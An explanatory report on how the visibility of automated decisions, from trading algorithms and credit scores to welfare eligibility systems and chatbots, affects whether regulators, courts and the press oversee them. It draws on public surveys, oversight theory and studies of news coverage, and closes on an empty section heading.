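# How the public visibility of automated decisions affects whether they are overseen

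## What makes an automated decision visible, and what counts as oversight?

An automated decision is a decision about a person, a firm or an object that software makes, or largely settles before a human approves it. Software decides, or helps to decide, who gets a loan, which benefit claims go to a fraud investigator, the price at which a share order enters the market, the sequence in which aircraft land, and what a chatbot tells its user. How much a human contributes varies widely. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) distinguishes fully automated decisions from mixed ones, in which an official decides with the software's output available, and observes that public bodies mostly use the mixed kind.

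The definition has to include mixed decisions because the law often leaves them out. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Smith's *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (2025) points out that this right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a clerk approves the software's recommendation, the decision can fall outside the right, even if the clerk gave it little thought. Governments also use different terms for these systems. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, 2021) reviewed more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. It found that some policies referred to "algorithms" and others to "automated decision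 systems" or "data analytics", and that agencies were unsure whether they had to comply. An agency that does not consider its spreadsheet model an algorithm will not apply the algorithm policy to it.

Much of the software that makes automated decisions is back-office software, which works inside an organisation. Unlike users of a chatbot, the people it affects never deal with it directly. This difference raises the question of whether automated decisions get more oversight when people can see them. Oversight here means checking by someone with the power to correct the decision.

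### Visible to whom?

An automated decision is visible to the extent that people can notice both the decision and the software's part in it. People often notice only one of these. For example, a claimant might learn from a letter that her payment has stopped, but not that a program flagged her file after comparing it with tax records.

It also matters who sees an automated decision. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account unless it has a critical audience. The audiences that matter most for oversight are the person affected, the public and an inspector.

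An automated decision is visible to the person affected if she knows that software made it, and perhaps why. Smith argues that an explanation of one benefit refusal can reveal nothing about biased data or a private vendor's influence on the design. Suppose a lender's model wrongly turns down 5 in every 100 reliable borrowers from one group and 15 in every 100 from another. Even if each of those rejected borrowers received a truthful letter of reasons, none of them could detect the pattern. To find it, somebody with the results for everyone has to work out the distribution of error rates across groups, which *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) calls an error profile.

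Public visibility is largely a matter of salience, which is how much attention the public and the news give to a subject at a given time. Researchers mostly measure it by counting how often news coverage mentions a topic, according to the methods entry *Issue salience (Public Diplomacy)*. In *Measuring Issue Salience*, Epstein and Segal use press coverage to judge which issues US Supreme Court justices regarded as important, and they recommend it partly because other researchers can repeat the count. The measure is convenient, but it tracks attention to a subject, which need not make any one system visible. Newspapers can cover "AI" on the front page for a year while no reporter looks at the program in a particular benefits office.

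An inspector needs access to the data and logic behind a decision, which comes from legal powers and good records rather than publicity. In the EU, Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive II (MiFID II) obliges an investment firm to tell its regulator if it trades by algorithm. The regulator may then require a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on the system, its main risk controls and details of its tests, and may ask for more information at any time. A firm that trades at high frequency must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones. The regulator can therefore ask for nearly everything about these systems, even though few people outside finance could explain what they do.

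Legal access is of no use to inspectors who cannot interpret the information they obtain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* notes that many regulators have never had to inspect an algorithm and lack some of the skills and powers to do so.

An automated decision can be more visible to some people than to others. A US lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons, so the applicant may learn more about the decision than the press has reported. Chatbot users know that software is answering them, and the press often writes about chatbots, but the developer holds the model and the conversation logs. An official with no legal right to either sees about as much as an ordinary user. A state auditor, meanwhile, can read the code of a benefits system that its claimants have never heard of.

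Some of this separation is deliberate. An organisation may fear that applicants who learn the rules will game them to win results they do not merit, or that competitors will copy the design. Cofone and Strandburg think organisations invoke both fears too freely, since secrecy can also hide poor or self-serving choices. They propose releasing different information to different audiences. Error rates can be public because they do not help anyone game the rules or copy the design, while more sensitive details can go to an independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that restricts who may read them. They still regard public disclosure as the ideal where possible, partly because auditors and agencies have their own interests and need oversight too.

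### What counts as oversight

Definitions of oversight vary with the overseer. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes oversight by the US Congress as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programmes and policies. For automated decisions, a useful definition requires the power to correct them. Busuioc explains why, using the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which a decision-maker must supply information, explain and justify what it did, and face possible consequences. Supplying information is only the first step, so a newspaper investigation is not oversight by this standard, though it may well lead to it.

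The main forms are these:

- Binding rules: legal duties or bans that apply before or during a system's use, including conditions that a government writes into its contracts with suppliers.
- Inspection: a regulator examines the system against a legal standard.
- Audit: an independent reviewer examines the system or tests a specific suspicion about it, for instance by comparing inputs and outputs for signs of racial bias.
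- Appeal: the person affected asks a neutral body to reconsider the decision.
- Litigation: a court hears a claim against whoever runs the system and can order a remedy.
- Inquiry: a legislature or commission investigates what happened, usually after something has gone wrong.

Several policies that governments list under algorithmic accountability fall short of this. One of the eight policy types in the 2021 review consists of principles and guidelines that bind nobody. Another is the impact assessment, in which an agency sets out the possible harms of a system before using it; in practice, agencies mostly assessed themselves and often did not publish the result. A third type, the oversight body, includes some committees that only advise. The word "audit" needs the most care because, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns, a law that calls for an audit may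 mean either a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data or a self-assessment. An outside review belongs on the list above when someone can act on its findings, but a company's self-assessment does not.

Overseers also differ in what prompts them to act. Under routine inspection, they look for faults on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained, as when a food inspector visits every restaurant once a year. Under complaint-driven oversight, they act when an affected person, a journalist or a group raises the alarm, as when an inspector visits a restaurant after a diner falls ill. Political scientists call these "police patrols" and "fire alarms", terms that Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced in 1984. The Congressional Research Service gives the annual budget hearings of federal agencies as an example of a patrol, and Congress's 2014 investigation of veterans'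 hospitals, after news reports of long waits for care, as an example of an alarm. In McCubbins and Schwartz's account, fire alarms require Congress to create the rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and seek a remedy.

Appeals and most litigation start with a complaint, while inspections and audits can start with or without one. Only complaint-driven oversight depends on somebody outside the organisation noticing a problem. Smith adds that many people do not know their rights, let alone that someone has infringed them. Even a successful complaint may leave the software uncorrected. A claimant who appeals against a wrong benefit calculation can win back her money without learning that a program produced the error, and the program may repeat it in the next file.

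### Five systems

Trading algorithms, credit scores, air traffic tools, welfare eligibility systems and chatbots are useful to compare because they differ widely in who can see them.

EU law, as summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), counts trading as algorithmic when a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price, size or timing. Software that only passes the order to an exchange does not qualify. Algorithmic trading decisions affect trading firms and investors, who see prices but not the programs behind them. National regulators see the programs, and ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, has written guidance to help them supervise these systems day to day, including those that use AI.

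A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders use it to approve or refuse an application, and often to set the interest rate. The borrower sees the outcome and sometimes the reasons, but not the formula, which the company that built it keeps private.

Some air traffic control programs calculate the order and time at which aircraft should reach a runway. The controller gives the instructions and can change the suggested order, so this is a mixed decision about aircraft. Controllers see the software at work, while passengers notice at most a late landing.

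Welfare eligibility systems check claims for benefits, calculate payments or flag claimants for investigation. Claimants often have little money to fall back on. They deal with an agency and its letters, and may not know that software shaped what the letters say.

Chatbots fit the definition of an automated decision less closely. The software decides how to answer a user and which requests to refuse. The user sees each answer as it arrives, but perhaps nobody else ever sees the conversation.

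The table gives rough judgements, and practice differs between countries.

| System | Visible to the person affected? | Visible to the public? | Visible to an inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithms | Barely: investors see prices | Low | High in the EU: regulators can demand strategies, limits, test details and order records |
| Credit scores | Partly: the outcome, and in the US the reasons for a refusal | Low | Fairly high: financial regulators can examine lenders |
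| Air traffic tools | Controllers see them; passengers do not | Low | High: aviation safety authorities oversee the equipment and its use |
| Welfare eligibility systems | Partly: the decision, often without the software | Low in ordinary times | Uneven: state auditors can look, but many do so only occasionally |
| Chatbots | High: the user deals with the software itself | High | Uneven: developers hold the models and logs, and legal rights of access are recent |

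Some survey evidence supports the "low" entries for credit and welfare. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, describes both uses as less visible in public discourse and reports that far more people were aware of the technology behind chatbots. Access looks almost inversely related to visibility, since it is best in two fields that the public hardly thinks about. Five rows cannot prove much, however, and finance and aviation had powerful regulators long before software took over the work, for reasons that may have little to do with public attention.

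### The claim under test

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford observe that people sometimes treat seeing a system as equivalent to understanding and governing it, and they give ten reasons to doubt this. There is still some support for the claim that visibility brings oversight. Officials interviewed for the 2021 review described the risk of bad press as a real incentive to put accountability policies into practice, and the review holds that accountability depends on the public knowing that such systems exist.

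Part of the claim is true by definition, because nobody can check a system without some access to it. Serious oversight therefore always involves visibility to an inspector. The open question is how oversight relates to visibility to the other two audiences. Public visibility is not necessary for oversight if trading supervision works while the public pays no attention, and it is not sufficient if a famous system goes unchecked.

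Public attention can take the form of scrutiny or backlash. Scrutiny examines how a system works and leads to specific corrections, as when an auditor traces wrong refusals to a faulty data match and the agency repairs it. Backlash is hostile attention that leads to withdrawal, a ban or a rushed rule without a finding about what went wrong. A ban can be a specific correction if an inquiry establishes that nobody can make the system accurate enough for its purpose. Overly close attention is not the only possible cause of backlash. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns in its survey report that backlash could follow if governments fail to give people the protection they expect.

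Complacency means that people whose job is to check a system check it less because it seems to work or seems to be someone else's responsibility. Obscurity can cause complacency, since an official who never hears of a problem may stop looking for one. Visibility can cause it too, because a published audit or a prominent human sign-off may persuade each person involved that someone else has done the checking. This risk grows when several agencies and suppliers share one system. Public attention may also fade without changing anything. Either outcome would count against the claim that visibility improves oversight.

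## Which automated decisions do people know about, and why do some failures stay hidden?

The most detailed evidence on which automated decisions the public knows about comes from a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers described eight specific uses of AI and asked people whether they had heard of each one. The research organisation NatCen surveyed members of its randomly recruited panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024. NatCen reports in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that 62% of the 5,650 members it invited took part, 222 of them by phone. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

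Of those surveyed, 93% had heard of driverless cars, 90% of facial recognition in policing, and 61% of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only 24% had heard of software that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% of software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The researchers think their sample still has too few people with weak digital skills, so true awareness may be lower.

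Awareness of a technology does not match how often people encounter it. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists driverless cars as not yet part of everyday life in the UK, and loan and welfare assessment as already in operation. Press coverage explains the awareness ranking better, though not perfectly. Only 25% had heard of mental health chatbots, even though users deal with them directly.

The researchers asked about personal experience only for the two kinds of chatbot. They left out the other uses because people would probably struggle to say whether, for example, AI had helped decide their loan application.

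### Newer surveys

Almost everyone is now aware of AI in general. DSIT (2026), the UK government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 or over between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 97% were aware of AI and that 56% had in the previous three months used a tool that generates text or speech. But its questions about use covered chatbots, voice assistants, image generators, workplace systems and robots, all of which people operate themselves, so the survey is little help in judging how many people know about back-office software.

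US figures are similar. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. About half used chatbots. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, but that survey recruited online without random sampling, which may have over-represented people who use such tools. Its results also suggest that people who use AI don't necessarily understand it. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right on average, against 48% for the whole sample.

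For its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), Consumer Reports told 4,073 US adults that financial companies already use AI, then asked where they thought it was used. Customer service chatbots were the most common answer, at 71%, while 52% chose the approval and rejection of credit. Asked what they had personally encountered, 46% named a chatbot and only 16% an automated credit decision. Part of the drop from 52% to 16% must come from people who had not applied for credit. Consumer Reports still treats the second question partly as a test of what people notice, since AI has probably affected their finances more than they know.

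Sometimes even the organisation that runs the software does not recognise that it is making decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated hiring tools. According to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026), most employers said their tools only supported human decisions, but many tools were in practice deciding without meaningful human involvement. These employers had volunteered to talk to the ICO, so practice elsewhere could well be worse. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that employers must tell candidates more.

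Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* reports that participants in focus groups for the ICO often assumed a decision was either human or fully automated. An applicant who assumes this will probably take a rejection signed by a recruiter as the recruiter's own judgement, even if software ranked her application too low for the recruiter to read.

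### Concern about systems few people have heard of

In the first wave of the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, in 2022/23, 44% of people were concerned about AI that assesses welfare eligibility. In the second wave, 59% were concerned, although awareness had not risen significantly. Only 18% had heard of this use, so at least 41% were concerned about something they had just learned about from the survey.

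The size of the rise is uncertain because the two waves questioned different people and the first left out Northern Ireland. The institute treats comparisons between them as indicative. Some of the increase probably reflects growing unease about AI in general. Concern also rose for most of the other uses covered in both waves, and in the US, Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. But concern rose most sharply for welfare, so general unease may not fully explain the increase.

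People's stated reasons were sensible. For welfare systems, 60% feared that staff would rely too heavily on the technology, 60% that it would not account for individual circumstances, and 54% that its decisions would lack transparency. Anyone could raise these objections to almost any such system without having seen one. They might lead a voter to support a new law, but they do not identify a faulty program or a wrong decision, and complaint-driven oversight cannot start without one.

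Telling people about these systems does not necessarily alarm them. When the researchers controlled for age, income, education and general views on technology, people who had heard of a use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. This held for six of the eight uses, including welfare and loans. The exceptions were police facial recognition and large language models, two of the three best known. The result is a correlation, and it may depend on where people heard about the system, since some may have learned of it from an agency's announcement of faster payments and others from a report of wrongful refusals.

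### How a failure comes to light

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a common medicine. She can check the dose against the packet. The conversation is still on her screen, so she can send a copy to a journalist or post it online. Strangers can then ask the chatbot the same question. If some get the same answer, the developer will find it hard to dismiss her report as a misunderstanding.

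Suppose a benefits program wrongly refuses a claim because it counted one month's wages twice. The claimant receives a letter saying her income is too high. To discover the error, she would have to know which figure the program used and where it came from, and the letter may include neither. If it doesn't mention software either, she might blame her own mistakes on the form or the official who signed the letter. Even if she wins an appeal, she can't submit invented claims to check whether the program repeats the error, because that would be fraud.

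Some chatbot failures are also hard to see. A user may not recognise a wrong answer, and nobody can tell from a single conversation that a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to people who write in dialect. Outsiders can still look for that pattern by sending the chatbot thousands of test messages, but they can't test most back-office systems this way unless the organisation gives them access.

Suppliers can add another barrier. An agency that buys its software may have no contractual right to see how the program assesses a claim, and the supplier may treat the design as a trade secret. The official who handles an appeal then cannot explain the refusal. The supplier could, but the claimant has no dealings with the supplier and may not know it exists.

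### From caseworkers to system designers

Automation also changed who inside an agency can notice a failure. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in the Dutch student grant system. Officials once knew many of the students, sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on, and had wide discretion over the size of a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

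When computers arrived in the mid-1960s, they stored information and printed the officials' decisions. They gradually took over more of the assessment, and each step they took over needed a standard rule. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which system analysts and software designers make the important choices. For instance, someone still has to decide what happens when a parent's income is missing, but now decides it once for every student in that position.

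Designers get little warning when they make bad choices. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) notes that designers never see an individual case, while managers mainly check how many decisions the system produces. It also cites Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that reports and management information systems had replaced personal contact between the staff who handle cases and those who write the rules. As a result, caseworkers who hear the same complaint repeatedly may have no one to report it to.

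People may not be sent the decisions that affect them. In 2014, computers decided 77% of applications for Dutch child benefit, a scheme with just under two million claimants. When a child turns 6 or 12, the entitlement changes automatically, and parents receive the decision only if they ask for it. Errors can also start in a different agency from the one that acts on them. The Dutch tax authority's computers decide about 90% of the 11 million returns it receives each year, and the incomes they establish go into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested schemes. A parent who loses a supplement because of a wrong income figure would naturally complain to the agency that stopped the money rather than to the tax authority, which produced the figure.

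The older system was not open either. Zouridis and colleagues point out that, into the 1980s, Dutch officials worked with few detailed rules, no independent administrative judge and hardly any outside accountability. The assumption about sewing was an informal code, and a student who received less because of it might never have found out. A rule in software is at least written in a form that an inspector can read, and the software applies it the same way every time. A bad rule therefore does more damage, but it is also easier to find for anyone with access to the code and the records.

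### How many cases it takes to see a pattern

Anyone who compares error rates between groups needs enough cases to rule out chance. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 6% of eligible claimants from one group and 3% from a second. An analyst wants to detect this gap, accepting a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists (the significance level) and wanting an 80% chance of finding a real one of this size (the power). The number of eligible claims she needs from each group is roughly

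$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.06 - 0.03)^2} \approx 745$$

or about 750 in round numbers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two error rates would vary by chance, and the bottom line is the square of the gap, which is why small gaps are so expensive to find. To detect 4.5% against 3%, she would need about 2,500 claims per group.

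With 750 claims from each group, she would expect about 45 wrong refusals in the first and 22 or 23 in the second. With only 100 from each, she would expect 6 and 3. Chance easily produces a difference that small, so she would detect the gap less than one time in five.

A claimant knows only her own case, and she cannot learn about other people's from an adverse action notice or similar letter. An advice charity sees more cases, but mostly those of people whose claims have failed. If twice as many of these people come from one group as from another, that group might suffer more errors, but it might also be larger or more likely to have heard of the charity. The charity cannot calculate an error rate without data on successful claims.

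Appeals are a poor substitute for the full records. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the 750 claims from each group lead to four or five successful appeals in the first group and two or three in the second. An analyst who counted only successful appeals would need about 7,800 eligible claims per group to detect the same gap. She would also have to assume that both groups are equally likely to appeal, which is doubtful if one has less money or is less confident dealing with officials.

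An agency that handles hundreds of thousands of claims has far more records than it needs to compare how often different groups are wrongly refused. But it also needs to know which group each claimant belongs to, and someone has to recheck a random sample of claims by hand, which is a form of routine inspection, to establish which refusals were wrong.

### Which harms reach the news

Journalists can sometimes reveal failures to the public that a single claimant cannot. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and the problems with COMPAS, a US program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. But such investigations make up a small part of newspaper coverage of AI.

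The same researchers collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the 27-country study, they used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles. Broad societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks and then harmful content. A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), sorted the coverage in six countries into seven categories of risk. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3% of the US articles and malicious use in 31.1%. In the UK, malicious use was the most common category, at 38.0%.

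The category that includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions received the least coverage, at 9.3% overall. Over-reliance was the fear UK respondents chose most often, or joint most often, for welfare systems, and 57% chose it for loan assessment. The low coverage makes sense because over-reliance rarely produces an event. When an official approves the software's recommendation without reading the file, there is nothing for a reporter to photograph or a claimant to describe. The language model was least accurate on this category, so the exact share is less certain than its low rank.

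These studies cannot show whether back-office failures get less coverage than chatbot failures, because their categories describe the type of harm, not the kind of system. A wrongful benefit refusal and an offensive chatbot answer could both count as discrimination. Examples of that category from US outlets include right-leaning complaints that Google's Gemini chatbot had portrayed the country's founding fathers as people of colour, and left-leaning reports on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. Anyone with a Gemini account could have looked for the first fault, but finding the second takes data on many applicants. The sample also leaves out paywalled articles, which include some of the more specialised financial reporting.

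Gaps in news coverage carry over into other records. Allaham and colleagues note that many sources in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, are newspaper articles. A failure that no reporter hears about will probably be missing from the database too, so a regulator who used it to choose which systems to inspect would tend to overlook the systems whose failures are hardest to see.

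## Does public attention cause governments to act?

Hidden failures do the most damage when overseers wait for other people to report them. According to an influential theory, legislators mostly do wait, and for good reasons. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) was a reply to critics who thought the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies because it did so little routine monitoring. A legislator who monitors agencies routinely spends much of her time on decisions that have harmed nobody, and she still misses some harmful ones because she can examine only a few. If she waits for complaints, citizens and interest groups do the work of finding problems, and the people she helps may vote for her.

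Officials may also behave better because they expect complaints. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains that a legislature that seems passive may therefore still be controlling its agencies. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) also says that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that these usually involve news headlines that catch it by surprise. But Congress also does plenty of oversight without a complaint, so the theory describes a tendency at best.

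Complaints are an uneven source of information. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) notes that people who raise alarms may not be credible because they have a stake in the outcome. Clients also complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one by mistake, a problem Cameron and Gordon discuss using work by the economist Canice Prendergast. Claimants' complaints about a benefits program would therefore reveal wrongful refusals but hardly any overpayments. People who complain too often may also be ignored. The best protection against these problems is evidence that the audience can easily check. Chatbot users can often supply such evidence, but benefit claimants usually can't.

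Bawn adds that when Congress designs the procedures for raising an alarm, it can make complaining easy for the groups it wants to help, while everyone else has to manage with whatever procedures exist.

### How many complaints get through

For a complaint about an automated decision to bring oversight, the person affected has to notice the harm, trace it to the decision that caused it, find a channel for complaining, and get a hearing from someone with the power to correct it. If $N$ people suffer the harm, the expected number of alarms is

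$$A = N \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{trace}} \times p_{\text{channel}} \times p_{\text{heard}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of people who complete that step among those who completed the earlier ones. The table uses invented percentages and 1,000 wronged people.

| Notice | Trace | Channel | Heard | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 7 |
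| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 32 |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 81 |

The top row might describe a back-office system and the bottom row a chatbot. Alarms about either have the same poor chance of a hearing, but the chatbot produces about fifty times as many. Fixing a single step achieves little. Even if the agency in the top row wrote to everyone so clearly that 90% noticed the harm, it would still hear from only about seven of them.

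An average of 1.6 alarms also leaves a fair chance of none. If people raise alarms independently of one another, the probability of none is $(1 - 0.0016)^{1000}$, or about 20%. For a smaller system that wrongs 100 people, it is 85%. In practice the chances are not independent, because the claimants all receive the same letter. If the letter leaves out the software, nearly all of them will fail to trace the harm to it, and the probability of no alarm will be higher than calculated. Dependence can also make alarms more likely, since one complaint that reaches the news may help hundreds of people recognise their own case.

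An overseer who relies on complaints also tends to rank problems in the wrong order. At the rates in the table, a chatbot that wrongs 100 people produces about eight alarms, while a benefits program that wrongs 1,000 produces one or two, so the overseer would investigate the chatbot first.

### Business influence and fading attention

Public attention may also determine who writes the rules. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of a book on the rules that govern corporate control, Culpepper (2010) argues that business influence over an issue falls as the public cares more about it. Until many people are interested, officials depend on companies for technical knowledge and politicians have little reason to learn the subject. After that, companies have to compete with other groups, and politicians start thinking about the next election. If this holds for back-office software,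 the suppliers and the agencies that buy from them will largely set its rules as long as nobody else is interested.

One reply is that people can raise or lower an issue's salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to it. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) introduces a set of case studies of such efforts. In Switzerland, executive pay drew little public attention until the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and the public learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative on executive pay in 2006, and 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013, over the objections of business. German banks deliberately raised the salience of rules on how much capital they had to hold. They wanted looser rules, so they persuaded unions and small firms that strict ones would reduce lending to those firms, and the EU loosened the requirements.

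The German case does not fit Culpepper's argument well, since business won a noisy fight. It also suggests that a dull technical subject can gain public attention if somebody can explain whom it affects. Morgan and Ibsen still think technical issues are less likely to become noisy. Even a skilled campaigner has to compete for attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) stresses that public attention is finite, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues. Reporters choose those issues partly by guessing what people want to hear about, which may not be what matters most.

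Attention also fades. Anthony Downs argued in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) that public interest in a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages. At first, few people except experts care about the problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. They gradually realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and finally another problem replaces the first. Downs thought that the programmes and institutions created during the enthusiastic stage often outlast the public's interest. If so, a few months of attention could do lasting good, provided a government uses them to set up something like routine inspection.

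*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the theory on US data, found that government organisations were most active during the peak of public concern or just after it. Public attention may have caused them to act, but the same pattern could appear without any such effect if a worsening problem alarmed the public and the government at the same time.

### Disaster relief and the Olympics

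To separate the two explanations, researchers need something that changes news coverage without changing the problem. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses competing news. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The US television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later, the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which released aid.

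Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Around 10% appeared on the networks' evening news, and 19% received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. They measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games were on in the days after a disaster, and by how many minutes the evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the following 40 days. Neither measure was related to how many people the disaster had killed or affected.

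A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories took up 2.4 extra minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. If competing news affects relief only by displacing coverage, then dividing one fall by the other gives the effect of coverage itself:

$$\frac{\text{fall in chance of relief}}{\text{fall in chance of coverage}} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

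The main estimate, which combines both measures and adjusts for the severity of the disaster, implies that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The standard error is 25 points, so an effect of 20 would be consistent with the data. The estimate applies only to marginal disasters, the ones that make the news only when little else is happening. Coverage doesn't change the outcome for huge earthquakes, which get relief anyway, or for minor landslides, which get none. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

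Events such as the Olympics or a sensational trial might reduce relief by distracting the officials who decide on it, rather than by displacing news coverage of disasters. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of disasters with the most competing news each year, leaving only ordinary and slow periods. The effect was as large or larger. An ambassador is unlikely to declare a disaster because there is little other news that week, so coverage is the better explanation. The study doesn't show why coverage increased relief. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, politicians may have wanted good publicity, or officials may have taken the coverage as a sign that voters cared.

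News networks' preferences affected who got help. A drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Coverage also depended much more on deaths than on the number of people affected. When ten times as many people were affected, the chance of relief rose by about 10 percentage points, but the chance of coverage rose by only 3. A faulty benefits program is more like a drought than a volcano, because it harms many people slowly, mostly without killing them.

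### Publicity and company conduct

Publicity can also change behaviour without any new action by a government. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about serious violators. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that one press release improved other employers' compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

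Johnson's study relies on a rule that OSHA did not make public. In most of its regions, OSHA issued a press release if the penalties from an inspection came to at least $40,000. A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is much like one with penalties of $39,000, except that the local paper is far more likely to write about it. Johnson compared what happened at nearby workplaces in the same sector after inspections just above and just below the cutoff. In the working version of the paper, Johnson (2017) reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at such workplaces within five kilometres, and that serious accidents also fell.

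Inspections are rare, which helps explain the size of the effect. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out about 75,000 in 2016, reaching fewer than 1% of US workplaces. An employer who never expected a visit might well take notice of a neighbour's name in the paper. But in the working paper, employers improved substantially where unions were strong, even if their own staff had no union, and showed no improvement where unions were weak. Johnson (2022) adds, in slides from a later talk, that the effect was larger in places with robust local newspapers. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the research that strong unions and robust local newspapers are both becoming rarer.

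*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) tracked local facilities of publicly listed US companies before and after a newspaper closed and compared them with facilities in places that kept their paper. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Newspapers often close in declining towns, where companies may cut corners anyway, so this design isolates the effect of a closure less well than Johnson's, although local economic conditions did not account for the result. The figures come from official enforcement records, so if reporters had also been tipping off regulators, some violations would have gone unrecorded after the closure, and the true increase would be larger.

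### What carries over to software

All of these studies concern harms that somebody had already found. Disaster researchers had recorded the storms, OSHA's inspectors had written up the violations before the press office publicised them, and the newspaper study covers only offences that a regulator penalised. The studies therefore show what publicity adds once a problem is known. They give much less reason to expect publicity to help with a benefits program that nobody has inspected, because there is no finding to publicise. Johnson's result supports inspecting a few systems and publicising the findings.

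Disaster relief was also unusually easy to grant. A single ambassador could declare a disaster, and before 2002 the declaration released at most $25,000 for the immediate effort. An agency that corrects a faulty program may have to establish what went wrong, reopen thousands of old decisions, repay people and admit fault. Officials have more reason to wait for bad press to pass when correction is this difficult. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients, ran for years after the press first criticised it. A vivid case can also provoke a government into doing too much.

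The effect of publicity on other employers might carry over quite well to automated decisions. Many agencies and lenders buy software from the same few suppliers, so a published finding about one agency or lender would be useful to the others. Whether they act on it probably depends on who can put pressure on them. Unionised workers can demand safer conditions soon after a story appears, but benefit claimants cannot strike, and many do not know that others are in the same position.

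### Responses to AI incidents

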